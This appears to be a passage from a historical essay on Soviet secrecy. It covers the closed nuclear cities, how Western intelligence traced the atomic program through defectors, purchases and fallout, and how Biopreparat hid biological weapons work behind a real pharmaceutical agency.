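None of the ten towns appeared on maps. In unclassified documents, officials called each town by the name of a real city plus a number, so Tomsk-7 looked like a postal district of Tomsk. Residents' identity papers gave a false place of residence. Siddiqi cites a decree of 17 March 1954 that gave five of the towns proper names, including Ozersk and Seversk, though Bukharin calls the towns' proper names "new". The public did not learn these names for decades. CIA analysts generally used the name of a nearby town or village.

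The builders chose forests deep inland, partly to hide the plants and partly to protect them from atomic attack. At Ozersk, concealment decided the site. On 14 November 1945 the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, wrote to Beria about Plant 817, the future plutonium complex, which planners had intended to build near the Ufa River. There it would have needed cooling towers, and their steam would have revealed it, especially in winter. Kurchatov preferred Lake Kyzyltash, whose water could cool the plant without towers. Someone had objected that enemy aircrews could navigate by the lake, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of much the same shape.

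At Zheleznogorsk the builders put the plutonium plant inside a mountain. Before construction began, the designers of both sites tried to remove signatures, which are signs of an activity that can be observed from outside, such as steam, heat and cooling towers.

The closed territory at Sarov covered 232 square kilometers inside double fences. The laboratories and test areas within it had further fences and armed patrols. Residents of the special zone around the territory needed permits, and nobody else could stay the night, hunt or pick mushrooms there. Local people must have understood that something important was inside.

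New arrivals signed an agreement not to reveal the town's work, the roads leading to it or the names of nearby rivers and lakes. Western analysts were then using such details to locate the German scientists. Censors read all the mail, and residents could not make private calls outside the town. At first residents could leave only on business, with rare exceptions for medical treatment and family emergencies. From about 1954 directors could let selected workers leave on vacation, and anyone who stayed in town received a bonus of half a month's pay. In 1957 all residents got passes that let them out for a day at a time.

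The construction workers were harder to control. Prisoners from at least 15 labor camps worked on the nuclear sites, more than 20,000 of them at Ozersk alone in late 1947. The secret police tried not to send anyone whose sentence would end within three years. Prisoners who had finished a nuclear project served the rest of their terms at Vorkuta, in the far north, and those released went to other remote regions. Some could not return to central Russia until 1955. Soldiers who had worked on the sites promised to keep silent for 25 years.

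Siddiqi argues that the closed cities adopted features of the camp system, above all its physical isolation and evasive language. The shared workforce and the timing make this plausible. In April 1948 officials at Ozersk introduced new rules for addressing mail, and in May the Interior Ministry gave code names to a group of special camps. But the camps got their mailbox numbers nine months after Ozersk changed its addresses, so the borrowing may have gone in both directions.

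### Defectors, purchases and returning Germans

Western governments first investigated the program through the scientists it recruited. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German wartime project, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. Four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the British government learned that Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, had flown to Moscow. Lowenhaupt recounts how analysts then traced the recruits to their employers.

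Adolf Krebs, one of the four German scientists who defected in early 1947, said that the German groups answered to a General "Sawiniaki". The analysts recognized the name as Zavenyagin, who had built the Magnitogorsk steelworks and the Norilsk nickel combine. One of Krebs's interviewers had represented the Soviet Union at the American atomic tests at Bikini in 1946.

Two Soviet defectors helped more. The first, nicknamed "Gong", defected in 1949. He had worked at a Moscow chemistry institute on porous metal membranes for enriching uranium, a problem with a 100,000-ruble prize for its solution. He reported that three numbered "special laboratories" got their priorities and supplies from the First Chief Directorate. His professor, Dmitry Petrov, had published the method in Soviet journals in 1947 and 1948 as research on "skeleton catalysts", a real subject in industrial chemistry. American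 analysts understood what the articles were about only because Gong told them.

The second defector was a secret police colonel nicknamed "Icarus", who had worked in the directorate's supply office and later at Wismut. In 1950 he gave the analysts the names of the directorate's purchasing officials in Berlin and told them that one of its warehouses was Post Box 200, Moscow. The address proved very useful two years later, when CIA agents found that the Berlin office was ordering several million square feet of fine nickel mesh a year and that at least one shipment had gone by air to Post Box 200. The analysts could think of only one use for so much mesh in an atomic program, as backing for enrichment membranes.

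Between 1946 and 1948, a group at Amtorg, the Soviet trade mission in New York, also bought about three million dollars' worth of goods that American analysts later linked to the atomic program. The purchases included machinery for an entire plant to extract radium from uranium ore waste. One member of the group was apparently the officer who had handled the German scientists' mail in Berlin. Soviet officials learned from some of their mistakes. After the Bitterfeld calcium shipments, freight from that plant carried only the address of a foreign trade office in Moscow, with order numbers of up to twelve digits. By the time American analysts had worked out the numbering system, its users had changed it.

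The richest material came from the Germans who went home in 1954 and 1955. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018), published by the National Security Archive, includes several of the resulting reports and a history of Operation Dragon, the British and American effort to track the scientists and bring them west. Hertz and most other group leaders stayed in the East. Riehl defected as soon as he learned he could not keep his Stalin Prize money, and many junior scientists also agreed to talk.

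The biophysicists in the Urals had worked on radioactive waste, which arrived under guard in steel canisters that sometimes leaked. They did not know that there was a reactor nearby, but they had heard that the waste came from a place called "Teche". American analysts already had that name on file. Teche was one of several villages east of Kyshtym that Soviet officials had removed from the official list of administrative centers in 1950. Anyone who compared the new list with the old one could see where the closed area was.

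When the Germans who had worked on uranium enrichment described the theory behind it, some of the symbols in their equations looked familiar to the interrogators. Someone traced the symbols to the wartime papers of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union inside the American bomb project.

The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) judged that the Germans had greatly accelerated Soviet research but had probably not contributed directly to weapons work. Soviet managers expected the Germans to go home eventually, so they gathered them at a few sites and kept them away from warheads. By 1951, managers at Obninsk were excluding the Germans from more and more of the institute's main work. The Germans' interrogators therefore learned a great deal about uranium metal and enrichment membranes but very little about bombs.

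### Fallout and photographs

The Soviet Union could not hide an atomic explosion in the open air. The U.S. Air Force began watching for a Soviet test about two years before anyone expected one, partly because of what analysts had learned from following the Germans. President Truman announced the first Soviet test on 23 September 1949. The next day TASS, the Soviet news agency, said openly that the country had an atomic weapon.

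American scientists compared radioactive debris from Soviet tests with debris from their own to work out a bomb's explosive power, its materials and how efficiently it had used them. They could also check Soviet claims. In August 1953 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, claimed that his country had the hydrogen bomb, and a CIA bulletin reported that no thermonuclear explosion had been detected up to the afternoon of 8 August. The Soviet Union first tested a thermonuclear device four days later.

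Eyewitness accounts were less exact. A man who worked at a soda plant in Kazakhstan told American interviewers about a fireball, shaking ground and air that seemed to be "tearing up". He dated the event to 8 December 1955, but a State Department official noted in the margin that the United States knew of no test that day. Burr concludes that the man almost certainly saw the 22 November explosion, the first Soviet test of a two-stage thermonuclear bomb.

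In 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop testing above ground, and American analysts lost most of the debris they had been collecting from Soviet tests. In 1965 they wrote that their estimates of Soviet weapon technology rested almost entirely on the tests up to 1962. Underground explosions still leaked some radioactive gas, but Soviet engineers later reduced the leaks.

Photographs from above showed the plants. Soviet rules banned all flights over the main sites, and according to Bukharin, no aircraft had crossed the Ozersk complex for almost 15 years when Gary Powers flew over it in an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960. A Soviet missile brought him down shortly afterward. An enrichment plant drew enormous amounts of electricity and covered a large area, so nobody could disguise it as a village. By 1965, American analysts had found every Soviet center that produced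 plutonium or enriched uranium, the warhead laboratory at Sarov, and the assembly plants at Lesnoy and Trekhgorny.

The CIA learned of even the plant inside the mountain without relying on aerial photographs. By mid-1957, before the plant produced any plutonium, a source who had been on the building site told the agency about eight watchtowers, entirely underground workshops and a "tremendous heat" rising from the elevator shaft. Some people there were convinced it was an atomic plant. Officers forbade the guards to speculate and kept reminding them of Regulation No. 303, which made excessive curiosity an offense.

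Bukharin considers long-range technical systems the best American sources on the program. Lowenhaupt, writing in 1967, insisted that analysts could not have understood the U-2 photographs of enrichment and uranium metal plants without the Germans. The two views are compatible, because photographs could show a building with a large power supply, but analysts needed someone who had worked in the program to explain what it might contain. In the mid-1950s, for example, analysts knew that there was an atomic facility near Lesnoy's big new power station, and they thought it the most likely place for enriching uranium with the German membranes. The returning scientists then said that plant was at Novouralsk, and in 1959 American analysts still did not know what Lesnoy was for.

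### The four dates of exposure

The earliest surviving clue to the new ministry concerns its minister, Malyshev. In July 1953 a Moscow evening newspaper revealed that he had been replaced as minister of transport and heavy machine building. Foreign observers suspected a purge, and the Moscow censor held back part of the Associated Press story. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953) of 15 July cited an old report that Malyshev had been involved in making equipment for the atomic program, and suggested that he might have left to run atomic energy in Beria's place. This was correct, but the bulletin, issued less than three weeks after Sredmash was created, did not mention the ministry.

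The summary of the joint estimate of February 1954 does not mention the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. It names only the First Chief Directorate, which had ceased to exist almost eight months earlier. A summary may leave out such details, so the omission does not prove that nobody knew about the ministry.

Anyone who already suspected that Malyshev's new job was in the nuclear weapons program needed only his new title to connect the ministry to it. A Soviet decision of 1 March 1955, published by the Wilson Center (1955), names the Ministry of Medium Machine Building (Sredmash) and relieves him as its minister. American analysts had probably made the connection by about then, though the declassified papers from 1953 and 1954 do not show it. The CIA's 1986 overview lists Sredmash under nuclear weapons, but this shows only that the connection had been made by 1986.

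The four dates look very different for the program, the ministry and the closed cities:

| What was hidden | First suspicion | Firm identification | Public exposure | Official admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The atomic weapons program | Summer 1945 | Late 1947 | September 1949 | September 1949 |
| The purpose of Sredmash | July 1953 | Probably mid-1950s | By 1986 at the latest | 1989 |
| The closed cities | From the late 1940s | Production centers by 1965 | Different for each city | 1992 |

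The late 1947 date for recognizing the program rests on Lowenhaupt's judgment about the calcium shipments, which convinced analysts that the Soviet Union was trying to build a large reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Analysts had also identified the organization responsible by 1950 at the latest, when Icarus gave an inside account of the First Chief Directorate. The 1989 date depends on treating the ministry's renaming as an admission, although Soviet officials had acknowledged the weapons themselves forty years earlier.

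The public learned about the closed cities piecemeal. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in Britain, wrote in 1976 about a disaster near Kyshtym, where a tank of radioactive waste at the Ozersk complex had exploded in September 1957. The Russian government officially identified the cities in 1992.

### What stayed hidden inside the buildings

Throughout these years, American analysts were much more certain that the program existed than of its size. In July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* told the president that analysts could not determine the project's exact status. They filled the gaps by assuming that Soviet work had followed a course similar to American, British and Canadian work.

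By February 1954, the same CIA summary that named the old directorate treated it as established that the Soviet Union had a large, high-priority nuclear program, a substantial stockpile of weapons, and the ability to produce explosions equivalent to anywhere from a few thousand to at least a million tons of TNT. The analysts were less certain about the size of the stockpile. Their examples of what the Soviet Union could build by mid-1957, with the material they expected it to have, included 800 bombs with a combined power of 32 million tons of TNT, or a mixture of large and small weapons totaling 97.5 million tons. These figures used an average value for enriched uranium because the analysts had too little evidence to estimate how much the plants could make. They called this one of the most serious gaps in their knowledge.

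Eleven years later they had closed only part of the gap. From photographs and studies of the electricity grid, they knew roughly how much power went into the enrichment plants. But they did not know how efficiently the plants used it, so their estimates of output remained very uncertain.

Warhead work was easier to hide when it did not need a large plant. Bukharin doubts that the CIA knew in the 1960s about the institutes and factories in Moscow, Novosibirsk and other large cities that designed or made the nonnuclear parts of warheads. From the air, such a factory looked like any other. The KGB helped nuclear sites prepare cover stories to explain their work, and crews at test sites handled the devices under a tent. Couriers carried the most sensitive documents, such as production figures for warhead assembly.

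The most successful concealment was at Novouralsk, the enrichment site that the returning Germans had helped analysts identify in 1955. American analysts believed that the Soviet Union enriched uranium only by gaseous diffusion, the method that used the membranes and consumed so much electricity. In 1957 Soviet engineers at Novouralsk started up a pilot plant with gas centrifuges, which use far less electricity. A full industrial plant was working by 1964, but in July of that year the American intelligence agencies still judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

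The analysts had good reason to consider centrifuges. German scientists at Sukhumi had worked on them, and one of the group, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, returned to the West and patented a design that Soviet engineers regarded as theirs. According to Nikolai Sinev, the chief Soviet centrifuge designer in the 1950s, officials in Moscow decided not to protest because doing so would have revealed that they were using the machine. They gave up any chance of patenting it abroad, and another participant in the project was still bitter about this in the 1990s. The silence kept the Soviet use of centrifuges secret. In 1967, three years after the industrial plant was complete, Lowenhaupt told his CIA colleagues that the centrifuge was among the methods from Sukhumi that the Soviet Union had never put into practice.

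## How did Biopreparat pass as a pharmaceutical agency?

Biopreparat passed as a pharmaceutical agency largely because it was one. Its plants made medicines, veterinary products and pesticides, and by the late 1980s it controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics. When asked what the agency made, its managers could point to real products, some of which they exported, whereas the dull name of Sredmash had only discouraged people from asking what that ministry made. The same organization also did weapons work, which the Ministry of Defense paid for.

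### A new program on the eve of a ban

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the program was doing badly. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later worked for Biopreparat, recalled that the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas suggests two reasons: most senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and was backed by Stalin and then, until 1964, by Nikita Khrushchev. Some geneticists had survived those years by taking jobs under false pretenses in physics and chemistry institutes. The Institute of Molecular Genetics, later a leading center, grew out of the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy. Soviet biologists therefore had some practice in disguising their work before Biopreparat existed.

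The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. He probably learned about the new methods of genetic engineering from foreign colleagues, and he was well placed to act on what he heard. He had joined the Communist Party at 28, became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36, and was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He seems to have concluded that the quickest way to get money for biology was to promise weapons. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas is not sure that Ovchinnikov ever said it. Nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind the program. Several of them thought he cared little about weapons and wanted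 political power and funds to hand out.

The best-known evidence about Ovchinnikov's campaign is a memorandum that the defector Pasechnik described at second hand. Ovchinnikov supposedly sent it to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 and modeled it on a physicist's 1938 memorandum to Stalin proposing a nuclear weapons program in secret cities. The 1938 date must be wrong, because nuclear fission was discovered only in the last weeks of that year. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) dates Ovchinnikov's approach to the Ministry of Defense to 1972 and describes him giving private lectures on genetics to Brezhnev and his aides. The book is the memoir of Ken Alibek, a military doctor who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988 and left for the United States in 1992. Alibek was still a student at the time of the decision and did not meet Ovchinnikov or Brezhnev then.

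Ovchinnikov also needed a supporter in the military. General Yefim Smirnov, a physician who had run the army's medical service during the Second World War, headed the General Staff directorate responsible for biological weapons. Genetic engineering gave him a new argument against the officers who wanted to shut his program down. Zilinskas thinks that the General Staff made the real decision, with Brezhnev's known approval. Soviet officials had a phrase for such cases, "there is an opinion", which meant that the leader had made up his mind and his subordinates should stop arguing. The General Staff then replaced Smirnov's directorate with a new one, the 15th, which he ran until 1985.

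Soviet diplomats were negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention in the same months. Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives that the Central Committee approved the program's expansion at the end of 1971, about four months before the signing. He also noted that the American and Soviet negotiators had dropped on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. Because no inspector would visit Soviet laboratories under the treaty, a cover had to withstand much less scrutiny than it would have under the British draft.

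### Why the founding dates differ

Different sources say that Biopreparat was founded in 1971, 1973 or 1974. Most of the disagreement disappears if the dates mark steps in one process:

- In 1971 the leadership issued a top secret edict giving priority to biotechnology for military use.
- In 1972 the Council of Ministers set up an interagency council on molecular biology and genetics to supervise the work. According to FAS's *Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry [Glavmikrobioprom]*, it brought together the Ministry of Defense, the Academy of Sciences, and the health and agriculture ministries.
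- In 1973 the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a secret joint decree creating Biopreparat to carry out the council's program.
- On 24 April 1974 Glavmikrobioprom, the civilian administration that ran the microbiological industry, issued Order 131, which set up Biopreparat as one of its own associations. Two months later several existing factories passed to the new body.

The 1973 decree created the weapons organization, and the 1974 order gave it an official civilian identity. The order was marked "for official use", a much lower restriction than top secret, so ordinary officials could presumably read it. Also in 1974, the government issued an edict on speeding up the use of biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry, which provided a credible civilian reason for the new biology institutes that began to appear.

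Zilinskas writes that the edict of 1971 ordered Biopreparat's creation, while FAS, Alibek and Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, credit the 1973 decree. The government may have decided in principle first and issued the founding decree later. An interview with a recent director of Ovchinnikov's old institute supports the later date. Praising his former boss, he listed three joint decrees, from 1973, 1981 and 1985, that had governed the whole effort. He described their subject as "biosecurity", so the official story was still being repeated after the Soviet Union ended.

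### A civilian agency run by officers

On paper, Biopreparat reported to Glavmikrobioprom and later to the Ministry of Medical and Microbiological Industries. Its headquarters was in a Moscow mansion, once the home of the vodka merchant Pyotr Smirnoff. The headquarters' official name, the Main Directorate of the Council of Soviet Ministers, did not refer to biology.

The 15th Directorate provided the money and supervised the work. Smithson, an American analyst who has visited 16 of the Soviet sites and interviewed more than a hundred of their scientists, adds that it supplied most of the staff. She probably means the senior staff, since she counts about 15,000 people in the directorate and twice as many in Biopreparat's weapons work. The state planning committee, Gosplan, kept the budget in a special department under a high-ranking general, out of reach of the civilian officials who handled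 the rest of the economy. Biopreparat's first head was a general. Yuri Kalinin, who ran it through the 1980s, was a lieutenant general from the army's chemical troops.

Biopreparat's officers dressed as civilians. Alibek was a colonel but never wore his uniform to work, and he carried two versions of the internal passport that every Soviet citizen needed. One showed his military rank and the other described him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat. His commander had reprimanded him for arriving in uniform on his first night at the Omutninsk plant in 1975.

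Each body also had a post box number of the kind introduced in 1967. Biopreparat was P.O. Box A-1063, the 15th Directorate was A-1968, and the Omutninsk plant used B-8389 in coded cables. The numbers did not fit the pharmaceutical cover well, because a drug company had no obvious need for a classified address. In public, the sites used their open names.

| Site | Open name | Part in the weapons program |
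|---|---|---|
| Obolensk, near Moscow | Institute of Applied Microbiology | Genetic engineering |
| Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk | Institute of Molecular Biology ("Vector") | Research on viruses |
| Leningrad | Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations | Techniques and equipment |
| Lyubuchany, near Moscow | Institute of Immunology | Research on drug-resistant strains |
| Omutninsk, western Russia | Omutninsk Scientific and Production Base | Training and reserve production |
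| Berdsk, near Novosibirsk | Berdsk Scientific and Production Base | Reserve production |
| Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan | Progress Scientific and Production Base | Production |

These names were closer to the truth than those of many post boxes. The Institute of Immunology did study immunology, and a visiting biologist would have expected to see cultures, animals and sealed rooms there. The lie was about the purpose of the research, which a visitor could not tell from looking at a laboratory.

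### Factories with a wartime job

Biopreparat's dual-use factories predated both the agency and the Biological Weapons Convention. Under Khrushchev, the government began building civilian microbiological plants that could switch to weapons production in a war. Construction at Berdsk started in 1957, and a decree of August 1958 ordered the plant at Omutninsk. That same month, the Ministry of Defense set up a technical bureau to help design such plants and keep their military sections ready. In 1974, the factories, which already had a civilian cover, moved to Biopreparat along with most of the bureau's key staff.

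The cover at Omutninsk worked well locally. The plant had made pesticides from microbes since the 1960s. More than ten thousand people lived and worked in the compound, which had dormitories, schools and its own heating plant. A concrete wall and an electric fence enclosed the working area, but the guards at the gate wore no uniforms and the place looked like other self-contained factories in remote parts of the country. The pesticide workers did not know why young doctors and engineers kept arriving to learn the trade. They took the newcomers for pampered graduates and made them scrub floors. Convicts serving ten years or more built the new weapons buildings under a secret contract with the Interior Ministry.

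One of these, Building 107, was laid out to hide its purpose. The outer ring contained offices, ordinary laboratories and Communist Party banners, and the dangerous work took place in sealed rooms further in. Alibek says a person could spend a whole day in the outer ring without noticing the dangerous work.

Buying equipment was also easier for Biopreparat than it had been for the nuclear program, because breweries, dairies and drug companies buy fermenters too. The nuclear program's orders for calcium and nickel mesh had given it away. At Berdsk in 1976, Alibek found hundreds of boxes of laboratory equipment, including fermenters from the United States and Japan and flasks from France. They had sat unopened for months because the factory's staff did not know how to set up a research laboratory.

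In peacetime a reserve plant might contain no weapons, so an inspector could have found only pesticides. Smithson reports, however, that some Biopreparat and military sites produced agents continuously. Estimates of the reserve plants' wartime capacity vary enormously. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* puts the whole complex's capacity in 1987 at 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week. Smithson gives Stepnogorsk alone a capacity of 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months, about 35 times as much per week, though the two figures may not measure the same product. She adds that the CIA and the Pentagon thought Alibek had exaggerated the quantities, but that American visitors to Stepnogorsk later found an astonishing capacity there.

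### A second story behind the first

Biopreparat had a second cover story for people who found out that a drug institute was working on plague. According to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), a provincial official who grew curious about the local Biopreparat institute would hear that its work was defensive and therefore secret. An outsider who learned of research on a dangerous virus would hear that it was for a vaccine. Because the Biological Weapons Convention allows protective research, Biopreparat's officials could give up the first story without admitting that they had broken the law.

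The second cover story was believable because the Soviet Union really had a secret defensive program. It was called Problem 5, after the fifth in a series of Health Ministry commissions on infectious disease, and a medical research institute in Moscow hosted it. The offensive program against people was code-named Ferment. Ferment scientists at Biopreparat knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover story. Problem 5 scientists, with the possible exception of a few directors, knew nothing about Ferment, so they could not reveal it.

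Much of Problem 5 took place in the anti-plague institutes, a national network that monitored outbreaks of plague and other dangerous diseases. The Ministry of Defense set the tasks and gave them code names such as "Lamp", which stood for a new antibiotic. Most of the scientists did not know that their work had anything to do with the military, so institute directors sometimes spent hours translating the orders into ordinary language for them and then translating the results back. In 1976, officials expanded the program because they worried that visitors to the 1980 Moscow Olympics might bring in exotic diseases.

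Defensive and offensive work overlapped. The anti-plague institutes had orders to report especially virulent strains found in the field to Biopreparat and the military. The institute at Volgograd worked closely with two Biopreparat institutes from 1983 to 1990. At Rostov, KGB officers broke into a scientist's office safe and took all his handwritten research notes.

The Ministry of Agriculture ran a separate program, code-named Ecology, to develop weapons against crops and livestock. Smithson counts about 10,000 staff at six facilities. Alibek writes that the ministry put many of its sites in the middle of towns to hide their military connection. As a boy in Alma-Ata, he played in a rusting factory across the street from his home. Years later, he read in an old report that the factory had made agents for such weapons until the early 1960s.

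### How large was the organization?

Estimates usually put Biopreparat at about 40 sites and 30,000 people, and the whole biological weapons program at about 65,000. Smithson counts just under 40 Biopreparat facilities, with roughly 30,000 of its staff in weapons work. Alibek gives more than 40 sites, some 30,000 Biopreparat employees, and more than 60,000 people in the program at its peak in the late 1980s. Tucker, another American weapons specialist, counts some 50 Biopreparat facilities and roughly 65,000 people in the whole program.

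The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Smithson cites both Alibek and Tucker for her numbers. Her staff figures are at least consistent with one another. Biopreparat's 30,000, the 15th Directorate's 15,000 and the Agriculture Ministry's 10,000 come to 55,000, which leaves 10,000 of her 65,000 total for the Health Ministry, the Academy and everyone else. Her site figures are harder to reconcile. She gives 40 to 50 for the entire program, but the Biopreparat sites, a dozen or so military institutes, six agricultural facilities, roughly a dozen sites under the Health Ministry and five Academy institutes add up to about 75. The lower number may leave out sites where weapons work was a sideline, though in a program built on dual use, nobody could say exactly which sites those were.

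Accounts of the funding conflict more sharply. Smithson writes that in the winter of 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for new agents and factories. Zilinskas writes that in 1987 Gorbachev approved a secret decree to scale the program back gradually. Alibek recalls that spending was close to a billion dollars in 1990 alone.

### What the staff were told

Biopreparat recruited top medical and science graduates and lied to them from the first meeting. In April 1975 a man came to the medical institute in Tomsk where Alibek was studying. He said he represented an organization attached to the Council of Ministers and that the work had "something to do with biological defense." The interview took less than ten minutes, and he told Alibek not to tell anyone about it, even his parents. At graduation Alibek heard that he was going to the Council of Ministers and assumed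 this meant Moscow. His letter of assignment gave only a post office box, which turned out to be in Omutninsk, about 600 miles east of Moscow.

Smithson describes four levels of access:

| Level | What scientists at that level learned |
|---|---|
| First | Their own research task, such as studying how a virus causes disease |
| Second | That the research would help defend the country against an aggressive American program |
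| Third | That the work was offensive, with an overview of selected weapons projects |
| Fourth | Details of particular weapons projects and some of the links between them |

She does not describe a first-level briefing, so the top row is based on her account of what newcomers knew. People at every level signed promises of secrecy, and few learned everything that their own institute did. New recruits noticed that they could not talk to colleagues in the next laboratory, a strange rule in science, and that some nearby buildings had unusual security. They grew more suspicious but could not safely discuss their suspicions.

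At the second level, officials told scientists that the work was defensive, yet Smithson also says that this briefing confirmed recruits' worst suspicions and that one of them vomited within minutes. Probably few believed the word "defensive". Alibek didn't, having grown up in a country where, he writes, people assumed that an official statement had little to do with the facts.

The KGB left people to infer the real purpose of the work, as Alibek's own briefing shows. The forms he signed at Omutninsk described top secret research for defensive purposes. An officer then told him in private that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty that forbade making biological weapons, but "we believe that the Americans are lying." The treaty would have allowed purely defensive work whether or not the Americans were lying, so the officer was excusing weapons work that he had not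 admitted to. Alibek said that he agreed, and the conversation was over in five minutes. No official ever raised the ethics of the work with him again.

Other scientists found out much more slowly. In *Toxic Archipelago* (Smithson 1999), one former weapons scientist recalls his shock on his first day at seeing the airtight doors of a high-containment laboratory. The director of another institute took about two years to realize that his research was part of a weapons project. He later received a short official briefing, after which the KGB stopped him from traveling to conferences abroad. Alibek may have understood sooner because he was an officer and his training plant was plainly preparing for mass production.

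One of Smithson's interviewees thought that scientists could refuse the work or quit, though their careers would suffer. Smithson wrote in a later article that many objected but feared extreme consequences. An officer certainly had less choice. After four months, Alibek asked his father, a wounded war veteran, to write to the minister of defense and request his son's transfer. The minister replied warmly that the country could not spare him. Alibek was flattered and stayed. Those who stayed also got better housing, access to special shops and long holidays. Pay at the weapons institutes was about 25 percent above the Soviet average, and about double for people who handled dangerous microbes.

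Top Soviet officials knew about the cover-up. The foreign minister, the defense minister and the Politburo member in charge of military industry all took part in the discussions of it that the National Security Archive has published.

### Did Soviet officials believe in a hidden American program?

The claim that the Americans were cheating was false, but some of the people who repeated it may have believed it. After President Nixon decided to end the program, the United States destroyed its biological weapons between 1970 and 1972 and invited American and foreign reporters to watch. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four officials to former weapons facilities that were becoming cancer research laboratories. He complained afterward that the visit had been superficial. Zilinskas quotes a reporter for *Science* who noted that the building was still much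 as the Army had left it, because the conversion had hardly begun. A suspicious visitor could therefore have doubted that the weapons work had ended.

American publications made things worse. In 1970 a U.S. Army journal ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", imaginary future agents that would harm only some races. A Soviet military journal would almost never have printed such a piece without official approval, and officers in Moscow probably assumed that the U.S. Army had approved this one. In 1977 two retired Soviet generals, citing Pentagon budget documents from 1963 and 1970, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States had long been researching "genetic weapons".

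According to the Soviet theory, the Americans had closed their military laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and private companies. The Soviet government was doing much the same with Biopreparat, so officials who knew about it had good reason to think such an arrangement possible. Smirnov also had a strong motive to promote the theory, because it saved his program, and military intelligence officers habitually exaggerated American strength to help generals get money.

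American intelligence may have added to the confusion. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the FBI and the CIA, passed his superiors false reports that the United States had kept a hidden biological weapons program after 1969. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000), a former intelligence analyst, links these reports to a Soviet decision to step up the work in January 1973 and asks whether American intelligence was too clever in deceiving the Soviets. Such operations were presumably meant to make Moscow waste money competing with a program that did not exist.

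If the Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, reports that arrived around the start of 1973 cannot have caused it. Soviet leaders were also worried much earlier. Garthoff found an archive index entry for a secret decree of August 1967 that called for Soviet preparations to match the American chemical and biological program, which was real at the time, but he could not obtain the decree itself.

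Leitenberg and Zilinskas make a narrower claim in their history of the program. According to a 2012 Bangor Daily News report, they think that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same, and that the false stories "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax work. This fits the dates better, because American disinformation could have helped Smirnov and his allies win arguments about the size of a program they had already started.

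## How long did Biopreparat deceive foreign governments?

Biopreparat deceived foreign governments for about fifteen years, from 1974 until late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran its institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. For much of that time, American and British intelligence officers suspected that the Soviet Union was working on biological weapons, but as far as the released papers show, they did not know that a pharmaceutical agency was running much of the work. Most of their early evidence pointed instead to the Ministry of Defense, which had its own biological weapons institutes.

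### Suspicion in the 1970s

American analysts knew little about Soviet biological weapons before the program expanded. *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996) cites two declassified estimates. In 1954 the analysts showed no knowledge of any specific program. In 1963 they believed the Soviet Union had an active research effort, but they had found no factory for mass production and no evidence of a stockpile. They added that existing laboratories and vaccine plants could make the agents in quantity. American analysts were therefore familiar with the idea behind Biopreparat's reserve factories ten years before Biopreparat existed.

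By the autumn of 1975, half a year after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, newspapers were reporting that Moscow might be breaking it. In June 1976 the London *Daily Telegraph* reported that six Soviet facilities were under suspicion. These were probably the six that, according to Leitenberg, American intelligence agencies identified in leaks to the press on and off for more than a decade. He counts all six as part of the wider network exposed in 1989. Some analysts therefore seem to have known several correct locations by the mid-1970s, but they could not tell from the locations alone which organization was in charge.

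Satellite photographs could show a remote test range more easily than the purpose of a laboratory. The Soviet military tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for Congress and the public, still labeled the site there a "candidate" test installation.

After the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, American officials became more confident and said so in public. Beecher's *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim* (1980) reported that the Carter administration had decided to reject the Soviet explanation that tainted meat was the cause. The CIA showed its reports to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long argued for a ban on biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he doubted them, partly because most came second-hand from Soviet doctors. The dispute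 was about a military institute rather than Biopreparat.

Arkady Shevchenko, the most senior Soviet witness of these years, also blamed the military. He had advised Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko during the treaty negotiations and later defected to the United States. In his 1985 memoir, which Leitenberg quotes, he described a debate that took place before Biopreparat existed. He recalled asking Defense Ministry officials why they opposed all inspection, and they told him that it would reveal how advanced the weapons were. When Gromyko wanted to sign the treaty for its propaganda value, the generals agreed, because "without international controls, who would know anyway?" Shevchenko wrote that the program was continuing and that a huge department of the Defense Ministry ran it.

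### Emigrants and secret estimates in the 1980s

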